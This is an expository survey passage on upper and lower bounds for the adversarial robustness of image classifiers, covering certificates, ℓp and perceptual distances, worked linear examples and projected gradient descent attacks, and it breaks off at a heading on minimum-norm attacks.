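# Upper and Lower Bounds on the Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning Models

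## What it means to bound a model's robustness

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine learning model err. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on such inputs to 2004 work on spam filters, which showed that a few careful changes to an email could mislead a linear filter and leave the message readable. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used the slope of a malware detector's score to choose which keywords to add to a malicious PDF file. Five to ten additions got the file past a linear detector almost every time. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, label a range of unrelated photographs as ostriches with barely visible changes. They found such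 a change for every image they tried, and they coined the term "adversarial examples".

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. In one of Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, a small network for reading handwritten digits lost all its accuracy to adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. An engineer therefore learns little about the worst disturbance by testing typical ones. The worst one usually can't be calculated directly, but researchers can bound it.

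### The basic quantities

A classifier is a function f that gives each input x one of a finite number of labels. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and pick the label with the highest score. With only two labels, one score is enough, and the label depends on whether that score is positive or negative.

A threat model specifies the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its trained parameters, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The adversary's capabilities are expressed as a perturbation set, which contains every input the adversary may substitute for the original input x. In the PDF experiments, an attacker could add keywords but not remove them, because removing them tends to corrupt the file. For images, the perturbation set is usually a ball containing every x′ within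 a distance ε of x.

Most of the literature uses one of three distances to measure the change δ = x′ − x, which is a list with one number per input value. The ℓ1 norm of δ is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ2 norm is its straight-line length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change. For δ = (0.3, −0.1, 0), they are 0.4, about 0.32 and 0.3. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, so the adversary can alter every pixel a little. Under an ℓ1 limit, changes to all pixels count toward the same total, so the adversary does better to concentrate on the few that most affect the model's output.

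Image files store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 in ℓ∞ therefore lets the adversary raise or lower every value by up to 8 of the 255 steps, about 3% of the range. The same notation means something different under another norm. Biggio and colleagues allowed 5000/255 in ℓ1 on digit images, which gave the adversary a total of 5,000 grey levels of change to distribute over the image.

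Three image datasets recur throughout the field. MNIST has 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, each 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. The usual version of ImageNet has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and models commonly receive each one as about 150,000 numbers. On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

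The robust radius of a model at x is the distance from x to the nearest input that the model classifies differently. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly throughout their perturbation set. At ε = 0 it equals ordinary accuracy, and it never rises as ε grows.

### Bounds on one model, and limits on every model

An attack is a search through the perturbation set for an input that the model gets wrong. If it finds one at distance 0.5, the robust radius is at most 0.5, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on the altered input. A failed search does not prove that no such input exists. In Biggio and colleagues' PDF experiments, neural networks at first looked much harder to evade than the other detectors because their score hardly varied around most malicious files, leaving the search with almost no slope to follow. Adding a term that drew the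 search towards regions full of legitimate files made evasion succeed much more often against the same networks with the same budget. Biggio and Roli describe white-box attacks as giving empirical upper bounds on how far a system's performance can degrade. That is fair for attackers who know less, but someone who knows just as much and searches better could degrade performance further.

A certificate is a proof, computed for one model and one input, that the prediction does not change within a stated radius. That radius is therefore a lower bound on the robust radius. The guarantee holds against every attack, including those not yet invented, whatever the attacker knows. The stated radius may be much smaller than the true one. Exact verification can find the true radius in principle, but it is NP-complete for ordinary networks, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recall in *Lipschitz Thinking*.

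Suppose now that a test set has 100 images, that 60 of them are still correctly classified after an attack at radius ε, and that 35 are correctly classified and have a certificate for that radius. Every one of the 35 is truly robust, and every truly robust image must be among the 60. Robust accuracy on this test set therefore lies between 35% and 60%, and the fate of 25 images is unknown. In general, as Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, write it out,

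certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy.

The left-hand inequality needs a proof. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) derives a lower bound on the smallest successful change, but the bound depends on how strongly the network can magnify small changes near the input, which the method estimates from samples. The resulting score, CLEVER, is therefore an estimate of a lower bound and may exceed the true radius. *A Geometrical Approach to Evaluate the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes it as often incorrect.

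A universal limit, unlike a bound for one trained model, is a theorem about every classifier on a given data distribution, or every classifier of a stated type. It caps the robust accuracy that any of these classifiers could reach. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gave an early example, showing that when the average inputs of two classes are close together, any linear classifier with a low error rate must have low robustness. Attacking a particular model could not establish such a limit, because a more robust model might exist.

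The wording of such theorems often causes confusion. In *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings*, Pydi and Jog (2019) study how much error an adversary can cause that no algorithm could remove. They state their results as lower bounds on adversarial risk, the probability of error under attack. A lower bound on risk is an upper bound on robustness. If the risk is at least 0.2 for every classifier, no classifier has a robust accuracy above 80%. The term "universal" can also be confusing, since the bound behind CLEVER is called universal because it covers all attacks on one network, not all networks.

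### The linear classifier, where the bounds meet

We can work out the robustness of a linear classifier with two labels by hand. Let the score be w·x + b with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, and take the input x = (3, 2). The score is 9 + 8 − 5 = 12, so the label is positive. Adding δ to the input changes the score by 3δ₁ + 4δ₂, and the adversary must lower the score by 12 to reach the boundary.

The robustness radius depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞, the adversary can lower both coordinates by the full ε, which lowers the score by 7ε, so the radius is 12/7 ≈ 1.71. Under ℓ1, the sizes of the two changes can add up to at most ε, so the adversary does best by changing only the second coordinate, which has the larger weight. This lowers the score by 4ε, so the radius is 12/4 = 3. Under ℓ2, the best direction is directly opposite to w. Since w has length 5, the radius is 12/5 = 2.4.

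The divisors 7, 4 and 5 are themselves norms of w: its ℓ1, ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms respectively. Each is the dual of the norm that limits the adversary. The dual norm of w is the most that a change of size 1 can add to or take from the score, or in symbols

‖w‖\* = max { |w·δ| : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 }.

For an ℓp budget the dual is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are dual to each other and ℓ2 is its own dual. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) proves the general formula, radius = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖\*. The proof combines a certificate and an attack. The certificate is Hölder's inequality, |w·δ| ≤ ‖δ‖ ‖w‖\*, which shows that no smaller change can reach the boundary. The attack is an explicit δ that turns the inequality into an equality. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives the same result geometrically, by expanding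 a ball around x until it first touches the boundary. In two dimensions the ball is a diamond for ℓ1, a disc for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞, and each touches the line at a different place.

The example also illustrates a universal limit if we add a second input, (−1, −1), whose true label is negative. Its score is −12, so its radii equal those of the first input. The two inputs are 5 apart in ℓ2, so their midpoint is 2.5 from each. Any classifier must give the midpoint one label or the other, so no classifier that is right on both inputs can have an ℓ2 radius above 2.5 at both. The classifier with w = (3, 4) has a radius of 2.4 at each input. Changing w to (4, 3) and b to −5.5 raises both radii to the limit of 2.5.

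| Norm of the change | Dual norm of w = (3, 4) | Smallest change that reaches the boundary from (3, 2) | Robust radius | Limit for any classifier | Weights that reach the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 4 | (0, −3) | 3 | 3.5 | (1, 1) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | (−1.44, −1.92) | 2.4 | 2.5 | (4, 3) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | (−1.71, −1.71) | 1.71 | 2 | (1, 0) |

Each norm has a different best classifier, so "the most robust model" has no meaning without a specified norm. For separable training data, *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) identifies the most robust linear classifier as the one with the largest margin, which here means the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point.

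In higher dimensions, the radii measured in different norms differ more. If all 784 weights of a linear digit classifier had the same size, its ℓ∞ radius would be 28 times smaller than its ℓ2 radius, because tiny changes to every pixel add up. A model does not have to be deep to be vulnerable, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued against treating vulnerability as a defect specific to deep networks. For a given linear classifier, changing the norm multiplies every radius by the same constant. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) shows that with more complicated boundaries, changing the norm can change the form of the relation between budget and error.

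### Stable predictions and correct ones

The calculation of 2.4 did not use the true label of (3, 2). If that label were negative, the classifier would be wrong there, but the certificate would be the same. Brau and colleagues note that, in general, where a model is confidently wrong, a certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. In the extreme case, a model that classifies every input as "cat" has an infinite robust radius at every input, but its accuracy on the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10 is 10%.

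This is why certified accuracy counts only inputs that the model also classifies correctly. Checking correctness requires labels, which are available for a test set but not once the model is in use. A certificate for a new input therefore guarantees only that the model's answer is stable.

Another difficulty is deciding what counts as an error at the altered input x′. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts definitions by what they compare the model's prediction at x′ with. Some use the model's prediction at x, so any changed prediction is a success for the adversary. Others use the true label of x′, so the adversary succeeds only if the model misclassifies x′. Robust accuracy, as defined above, uses the true label of x, which is equivalent to the changed-prediction test when the model classifies x correctly.

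The number of changes needed to alter a model's prediction can differ greatly from the number needed to make the model wrong. Diochnos and colleagues studied a case where inputs are random strings of bits and the right answer is "yes" exactly when certain bits are all 1. Suppose the right answer depends on 2 bits, but a badly trained model requires 40 bits to be 1. By their formulas, changing the model's prediction takes about 20 flipped bits on average, which looks very robust, but making the model wrong takes at most 3 on average. The model outputs "no" for almost every input, so an adversary only needs to set the two relevant bits to 1, which makes the right answer "yes" while the model's answer stays "no".

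A model can also fail by the changed-prediction standard without failing by the true-label standard. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, consider parity functions, which indicate whether the number of 1s among certain bits is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true answer, so a perfect model must change its answer too. It therefore fails on every input at a radius of one bit by the changed-prediction standard, although it never fails when judged by the true label at x′.

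Theorems also depend on which definition they use. The limit of 2.5 in the linear example assumes that each input keeps its label throughout the ball. If errors are instead measured against the true label at x′, a classifier that matches the truth everywhere has no errors at any radius, and the limit disappears. Diochnos and colleagues point out that a bound by Fawzi and colleagues for Gaussian inputs guarantees only that the prediction changes, which may not be a mistake. The limits that Diochnos and colleagues prove do guarantee mistakes, but only for classifiers that already make some errors. Gourdeau and colleagues also use the true-label definition in their impossibility theorem on learning from limited data. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) works out when several finer variants of these definitions agree.

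Attacks and certificates almost always test whether a prediction changes, rather than whether it is wrong, because nobody has the true label of every point in a ball. The two tests are equivalent for a correctly classified input if the true label stays the same across the whole perturbation set. Few people would doubt that it does for perturbations of 8/255 to a photograph, but larger perturbations can change the true label. When Biggio and colleagues allowed their attack to change a "3" by a total of 5,000 grey levels to make it a "7", and included the term that favours realistic images, the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. It is not obvious that a classifier would be wrong to label that image "7".

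## What a proof of robustness needs from the similarity measure

A robustness certificate covers every input in a perturbation set, so its value depends on which inputs the similarity measure places in that set. Those inputs should all have the same correct answer, and the measure's geometry should be simple enough to allow a proof about all of them at once. The ℓp norms have simple geometry, but the correct answer stays the same only within small radii. Measures that follow human judgement more closely usually have more complex geometry.

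A "1" can be drawn on a black image of 28 by 28 pixels as a vertical line of 20 white pixels. Shifting the line one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels and leaves a "1". Erasing the bottom eight pixels of the original line and drawing a bar of eight pixels to the left of its top changes only 16 pixels, but turns the image into a small "7". The shifted "1" is at a distance of 40 from the original in ℓ1 and 6.3 in ℓ2, while the "7" is at 16 and 4. Both are at distance 1 in ℓ∞. None of the three norms puts the shifted "1" closer to the original than the "7".

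### What different proofs use

A stable prediction is sure to stay correct only if the true label is the same throughout the perturbation set. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under this condition, no adversary limited to radius ε can push a model's accuracy below its certified accuracy. A verifier can establish that the prediction is stable, but whoever chose ε assumed that the true label doesn't change.

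Many proofs also need the triangle inequality, d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), which means that a detour through b is never shorter than the direct route. The ℓp norms satisfy it, and so does edit distance, which counts the changes between two texts. Proofs mainly use it to bound the distance from a point to a set, meaning the distance to the set's nearest member. If x′ is within ε of x, then x′ is at most ε farther from the set than x is, because one can reach the set from x′ by going through x. The same holds with x and x′ exchanged, so distance to a set is 1-Lipschitz, which means that it never changes by more than the input moves. Certificates for nearest-neighbour classifiers rely on this property, and so does the proof below that separated classes have a robust classifier.

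Bound propagation, which tracks ranges of possible values through a network layer by layer, also requires finding the largest value of a linear function over the perturbation set, because a network's first layer computes weighted sums of the input. For an ℓp ball, the dual norm gives this value directly, as it did for the linear classifier. For an irregular set, the method first has to enclose the set in a box or another simple shape, and the extra inputs inside that shape can make the proof fail even when the model is robust.

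Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over a classifier's predictions on noisy copies of an input. Its proof requires noise whose distribution changes little when the input moves a short distance, such as Gaussian noise under ℓ2. Some proofs of universal limits on robustness require knowing how fast a set of inputs grows when one adds every point within ε of it.

The measure must also give reliable values on inputs that an adversary chooses. Proofs about ℓp norms rarely include this requirement explicitly because a fixed formula meets it automatically. The requirement matters when a trained network computes the distance, because an adversary can then attack that network as well as the classifier.

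### Separated classes have a robust classifier

The triangle inequality is enough to prove that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are far enough apart (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*).

Let Dᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest member of class i, and let the classifier choose the class with the smallest Dᵢ. Suppose that inputs from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, and that the adversary moves an input x of class y to x′, at most ε away. Since x belongs to class y, D_y(x′) is at most ε. For any other class j, D_j(x) is more than 2ε, and moving to x′ can reduce it by at most ε, so D_j(x′) is more than ε. The classifier therefore correctly assigns x′ to class y.

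In the earlier linear example, the inputs (3, 2) and (−1, −1) were 5 apart in ℓ2. The distance classifier is robust at both for every radius below 2.5, which is the limit for any classifier. Yang and colleagues also allow separations of exactly 2ε, where a point midway between two classes can produce a tie.

They then used ℓ∞ to measure how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. These include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. For each dataset, they searched for the closest pair of training images with different labels, and for the closest pair of a test image and a training image with different labels.

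| Dataset | Usual attack radius ε | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Half the training separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

In every row the last column exceeds the usual attack radius, though only by half for SVHN. The figures leave out a few faulty images. In SVHN, for example, Yang and colleagues removed three of the 73,257 training images, because two were duplicates with different labels and one was very noisy. Once such images are removed, overlap between the classes does not prevent a classifier from being perfectly accurate and robust on these images at these radii.

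The proof doesn't show how to find such a classifier in practice, because it uses the distance to every possible image of a class, including images that nobody has seen. Replacing the full class with its training images gives a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can fail because a new photograph of a cat may be far from every cat in the training set. Yang and colleagues' trained networks were also much less accurate under attack than the theorem shows is possible. On CIFAR-10, a network they trained on adversarial examples was 43.5% accurate on test images under attack, about 50 points lower than on its training images. They blame the training methods for this, since the data are well separated.

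The theorem holds for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, even a useless one. Suppose we define the distance between any two different images as 1. All classes are then 1 apart, and the distance classifier is perfectly robust at a radius of 0.4. But a ball of that radius contains only the original image, so the guarantee covers no altered images.

### Where ℓp distance and meaning disagree

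No ℓ2 radius works well for the "1" in the example above. A ball that contains the shifted "1" needs a radius of at least 6.3, so it also contains the "7" at distance 4. A model that gave the same label throughout that ball would be wrong about the "7". In ℓ∞, the smallest ball that contains the shifted "1" has radius 1 and includes every possible image.

An adversary can exploit the second kind of error by changing an image's meaning while the model's prediction stays the same. Researchers call the result an invariance-based adversarial example. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argued that making a model robust to small perturbations can leave it more vulnerable to this attack, because the model learns to ignore changes that alter the image's meaning.

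Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Their automated attack takes a test digit and finds a similar training digit from another class, allowing small rotations and shifts to line the two up. It then moves the test digit's pixels towards those of the training digit as far as the ℓ∞ budget allows. They also made some examples by hand within the same budgets. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones.

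At ε = 0.3, the automated attack changed the label that people gave in 21% of cases, and the handmade examples did so in 26%. At ε = 0.4, the rates rose to 37% and 88%. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 on these images. Its labels matched the human labels on only about 60% of the automated examples and on 12% of the handmade ones, the latter being close to the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

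The certificates correctly proved that, for 87% of test digits, the model gave the original label throughout the ball. But the assumption that the original label remained the right one was false, and without it certified accuracy does not measure accuracy on the altered images. Yang and colleagues' measurements also suggest that a radius of 0.4 is too large. Complete robustness at that radius would require classes to be at least 0.8 apart, but the closest pair of MNIST training images with different labels is 0.737 apart.

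### Distances learned from human judgement

If pixel distances match meaning poorly, an obvious remedy is to use data from people to learn a better distance measure. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, passes two images through an image-recognition network and compares the network's internal responses, using weights fitted to people's judgements of which images look alike.

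*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (Ghildyal and Liu, 2023) compared LPIPS with older measures on 12,227 sets of three images, each a reference image and two distorted copies of it. For each set, all the human judges had chosen the same copy as more similar to the reference. The ℓ2 distance matched their choice on 79.7% of the sets, and the best-known version of LPIPS matched it on 92.4%.

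Ghildyal and Liu then altered the copy that each measure ranked as closer, to try to make the measure rank the other copy first. They changed each pixel value by at most about 4 of the 255 brightness steps and found the changes invisible on inspection. The attack reversed 78% of the rankings that LPIPS had got right and 24% of those that ℓ2 had got right. By their figures, LPIPS therefore kept correct rankings on about 20% of all the sets and ℓ2 on about 60%, even though LPIPS had matched human judgement better before the attack.

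The same attack reversed only 21% of the correct rankings of DISTS, another learned measure, but changing a single pixel reversed 67% of them. An attacker doesn't always need to know which measure is in use. Images that Ghildyal and Liu built against LPIPS also reversed 10% to 43% of the correct rankings of 18 other measures and variants.

An altered image can look the same as the original even as its LPIPS distance from the original grows. The image may then lie outside the perturbation set, where a certificate under LPIPS would not cover it. In 2020, Laidlaw and colleagues, whose work Ghildyal and Liu discuss, proposed limiting adversaries by LPIPS instead of an ℓp norm. They found evidence that the resulting sets nearly contain the usual ℓp and spatial attacks, but an adversary who attacks LPIPS itself may still be able to leave those sets with an invisible change.

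Learned distances can break the triangle inequality as well. DreamSim, a more recent measure, uses three vision networks to turn an image into a list of numbers, called its embedding. The distance between two images is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. If three embeddings lie in a plane at 0°, 60° and 120°, the middle one is 0.5 from each of the others. The triangle inequality would require the outer two to be at most 1 apart, but they are 1.5 apart.

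Kumar and Goldstein's 2021 proof for center smoothing, a method for certifying models whose output is not a simple label, uses the triangle inequality. Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) report in *LipSim* that the approximate version needed for perceptual distances makes the bound excessively loose. At least for cosine distance, this is easy to fix by using the square root of twice the distance. When all embeddings have length 1, this equals the straight-line distance between them, which obeys the triangle inequality.

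Making a learned distance reliable is harder. In 96% of cases on the NIGHT dataset, DreamSim agreed with people about which of two images was closer to a reference image. When Ghazanfari and colleagues attacked the reference image, agreement fell to 46% with an ℓ2 change of size 0.5 and below 1% with a change of size 2. Their earlier R-LPIPS trains LPIPS on adversarial examples, which makes it harder to fool but provides no guarantee.

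LipSim makes a proof of robustness possible by replacing DreamSim's networks with a single network f that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 by construction and trained to imitate DreamSim. Suppose we use f to decide whether image x₀ or x₁ is more similar to x, and all embeddings have length 1. The difference between x's cosine distances to the two images is then f(x)·(f(x₁) − f(x₀)). Changing x by δ moves f(x) by at most ‖δ‖₂, so it changes this difference by at most ‖δ‖₂ times the distance between f(x₀) and f(x₁). If the difference is 0.1 and f(x₀) and f(x₁) are 0.5 apart, no ℓ2 change smaller than 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 can reverse the decision.

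LipSim's guarantee comes with lower accuracy. It agreed with people on 85.6% of unaltered NIGHT examples, more than ten points below DreamSim. It still agreed on 72.2% after an attack of size 2, but its proven, or certified, scores were much lower, at 62.9% for radius 0.14 and 11.2% for radius 0.42. Training for a larger margin raised the certified score at radius 0.42 to 23.5% but lowered agreement on unaltered examples to 82.9%. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) questions the practical value of both R-LPIPS and LipSim because of such losses, and instead builds distances from adversarially trained vision models. One of these, a robust version of the DINO model, matched human judgements better than the original did, but adversarial training does not prove robustness.

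LipSim's certificate applies to the distance itself, with the adversary's changes to the image measured in ℓ2. A certificate for a classifier against changes measured in LipSim distance would be a different result. Because LipSim's embedding f is 1-Lipschitz, images that are close in ℓ2 are also close under LipSim. The reverse need not hold, since f may give similar embeddings to images with very different pixels. An ordinary ℓ2 certificate for a classifier therefore does not cover all the images within a given LipSim distance.

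Robustness under a learned distance is easy to prove if the classifier uses only the embedding f(x). If its score is w·f(x) + b and the sign decides the label, the label stays the same for every image whose embedding is closer to f(x) than |w·f(x) + b| / ‖w‖₂. The proof works for any f, including DreamSim's. But when Ghazanfari and colleagues altered 500 ImageNet images, each by an ℓ2 distance of 1, the typical DreamSim distance between an image and its altered copy was about 0.6. An altered image could easily fall outside the certified region even though people would see no difference. The guarantee is useful only if small pixel changes also cause small changes in f, which again requires an ℓp bound.

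Two certificates from 2026 that involve learned or perceptual measures also give their radius in ℓ2. *Evolutionary Adaptive Metric Learning* (2026) learns a distance for nearest-neighbour classification and proves that changing an input by s in ℓ2 alters this distance by at most κs, where κ depends on the trained model. Suppose the closest training example of the predicted class is at distance 1.0 and the closest example of any other class is at 1.6. The adversary can raise the first distance and lower the second by at most κs each, so the prediction cannot change while 2κs is below 0.6.

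*Double Down on Defense* (2026) certifies perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints for recognising copies of known images. If its smoothed system reports a match, no change to the submitted image within the certified ℓ2 radius can remove the match, provided the registered image stays fixed. Cropping or shifting a picture can easily exceed that radius, so the guarantee does not cover every copy a person would recognise.

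### Moving brightness and transforming images

Other substitutes also use a fixed formula, but with a geometry better suited to images. Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one image into another by moving brightness between pixels, where work is the amount of brightness moved times the distance it moves. Both images must have the same total brightness.

If distance is counted in horizontal and vertical steps, shifting the "1" by one pixel gives a Wasserstein distance of 20, because 20 units of brightness move one step each. Turning it into the "7" gives a distance of 160, because the eight pixels from the bottom move 124 steps up and 36 steps sideways in total. The shift is therefore the smaller change under Wasserstein distance, as it is to a person. However, shifting the "1" by eight pixels also gives a distance of 160, so a ball large enough to contain that shift also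 contains the "7". Moving a little brightness a short way can also close the gap at the top of a "4" and make it look like a "9".

Wasserstein distance satisfies the triangle inequality and gives a simple bound on how much a linear function can change. Suppose a linear classifier has one weight per pixel and neighbouring weights differ by at most L. Moving one unit of brightness by one step changes the score by at most L, so a rearrangement at Wasserstein distance c changes it by at most Lc. If the score is 10 and L is 0.4, the certified radius is 25, which covers the one-pixel shift of the "1". Levine and Feizi built a smoothing certificate on a similar idea in 2020, describing each change as a flow of brightness between neighbouring pixels and adding noise to the flow.

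A more direct way to handle rotations and shifts is to specify the transformation and limit its parameters. The perturbation set might contain every rotation of an image by up to 10 degrees. Mangal and colleagues note that no ℓp ball around an image can represent such a set, but one can limit the transformation's parameters. A person can usually pick a range in which the label stays fixed, although a "6" turned upside down becomes a "9". The set also has very few dimensions. The rotations of a CIFAR-10 image, for example, form a curve in a 3,072-dimensional space.

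For some transformations this makes certification easier. If an adversary adds the same amount b to both inputs of a linear classifier with weights 3 and −4, as when brightening an image, the score changes by 3b − 4b = −b. An ℓ∞ adversary can change the score by up to 7b, because it can raise one input by b and lower the other by b. The robust radius for brightening is therefore seven times the ℓ∞ radius.

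Rotations are harder because software computes each new pixel by interpolating between old ones, so pixel values depend on the angle in a complicated way. The proof must cover every angle in the range, including those between any that have been tested. DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2019, encloses each pixel value between two linear functions of the transformation's parameters. A bound-propagation method can then work with the enclosed region.

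TSS (Li et al., 2021) smooths with random transformations instead of pixel noise. The method is simplest for transformations that combine exactly. For example, a shift of two pixels followed by a shift of three equals a shift of five, except near the edges of the image. Two rotations with interpolation do not quite equal one larger rotation, so TSS also has to bound the resulting error.

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) uses parameter ranges to study embeddings instead of labels. It defines a model's sensitivity as half the largest distance between the embeddings of any two versions of an image within the range. Testing a finite number of settings could miss the pair with the largest distance, so it cannot replace a proof.

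A certificate for rotations covers only rotations. It doesn't cover a rotated image with slight noise added, unless the proof also allows for pixel changes. The separation theorem is of little use here. If distance means the smallest shift that turns one image into another, the "1" and the "7" are infinitely far apart, as are almost any two photographs. The classes are then separated at every radius, but only with respect to shifts.

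The table below compares these measures on the properties where they differ most. "Learned distance" means measures such as LPIPS, and the LipSim row describes its cosine distance.

| Measure | Label stays fixed nearby | Triangle inequality | Largest value of a linear function | Noise for smoothing | Reliable under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓp norm | Only at small radii | Yes | Dual norm | Added to pixels | Yes |
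| Learned distance | More often, on unaltered images | Not in general | No general formula | No general recipe | No |
| LipSim | More often, with some loss of human agreement | After taking a square root | No general formula | No general recipe | Within a certified ℓ2 radius |
| Wasserstein | Better for small shifts | Yes | Linear optimisation | Added to flows | Yes |
| Transformation parameters | Within a suitable range | If transformations combine exactly | Search or enclosure over parameters | Added to parameters | Yes |

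### Can similarity of meaning be formalised?

None of these measures matches meaning exactly, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that constructing one that did would be as hard as solving the classification task. If a distance always placed an input closer to members of its own class than to members of any other, anyone with one labelled example per class could label a new input without error by finding the closest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier would provide such a distance, set to 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 between inputs with different labels. A researcher who needs a perfect distance before training a robust classifier therefore needs the classification task to be solved already.

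The argument is sound for a distance measure that must be right about every pair of inputs. Most certificates require only that labels do not change within a short distance of the inputs in question. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 meets that condition for ordinary photographs, and defining it does not require solving image recognition. Better but imperfect measures may also help. Ghildyal and Liu cite 2020 work by Mahloujifar and colleagues in which a better model of what people can perceive led to stronger guarantees for image classifiers.

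Mangal and colleagues doubt that a general notion of semantic similarity can be specified precisely enough for certification. A second network could assess whether two images are similar, but it would be opaque and possibly unreliable. They regard certification that depends on such a network as unsound, because an adversary might fool both it and the classifier. LipSim partly answers this objection because its similarity network has its own guarantee, but that guarantee is again an ℓ2 certificate and covers only small changes.

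Mangal and colleagues defend ℓp robustness as a minimal requirement. People often cannot see very small pixel changes, and a model that is safe to use should not change its answer because of them. They also note that researchers have adapted ℓp methods to rotations and other transformations, and they cite evidence that improving ℓp robustness can improve robustness to other changes. They acknowledge the common complaints that real attackers need not stay inside an ℓp ball and that many cannot control every pixel, although the threat model assumes they can.

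The case for a minimal requirement is convincing as long as the changes are too small to affect the label. It fails at ε = 0.4 on MNIST, where a model that met the requirement on Tramèr and colleagues' handmade examples would disagree with human readers on most of them. The safe radius also varies between images, but certified accuracy normally uses the same ε for the whole test set. A smaller change can alter the label of a "1" that already looks a little like a "7" than of a clear "1".

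## Upper bounds from attacks

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender must show that no method can. A failed attack is weak evidence of robustness because it tests very few of the images in the ball. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number levels, so the ball can contain 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with 3,780 digits. A typical attack tries a few hundred or a few thousand of them.

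### Projected gradient descent

Attackers try to increase a loss L, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. They don't search using the label alone because it flips abruptly, so they couldn't see whether they were getting close. The usual loss is cross-entropy. The network converts its scores into probabilities, and the loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the true class. The gradient of the loss measures how fast the loss would rise as each pixel value increased.

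The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used both to test networks and to train them. For an ℓ∞ budget, it repeats

x_{k+1} = Proj( x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k)) ).

The gradient step moves every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection then moves any value outside the ball back to the nearest permitted one. Suppose a pixel was originally at 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, the budget is 8 and α is 2. If the pixel is now at 107 and the gradient is positive, the step moves it to 109 and the projection brings it back to 108. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shortens the total change to length ε if it is longer than that.

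We can run PGD on the earlier linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5, starting from (3, 2), where the score is 12. With ε = 2 and α = 0.5, each step lowers both coordinates by 0.5 and the score by 3.5. After four steps the search reaches (1, 0), where the score is −2 and the label has changed. This proves that the robust radius is at most 2, although its true value is 1.71. With ε = 1.5, the search would stop at a score of 1.5 without changing the label, because the model is robust at that radius. On a neural network, the gradient varies with the input, and the same failure might only mean that the search reached a local maximum of the loss, where every small move lowers it.

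Restarts reduce this risk because the attacker runs PGD from many random points in the ball and needs only one run to succeed. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starting points for each of several test images. The runs ended at widely separated points, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that a network which resists PGD will resist any attack that relies only on gradients, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist.

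Adversarial training uses the same search as a defence, training the network on the altered images that PGD finds. Brau and colleagues point out that PGD only approximates the worst case, so the training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

### Minimum-norm attacks
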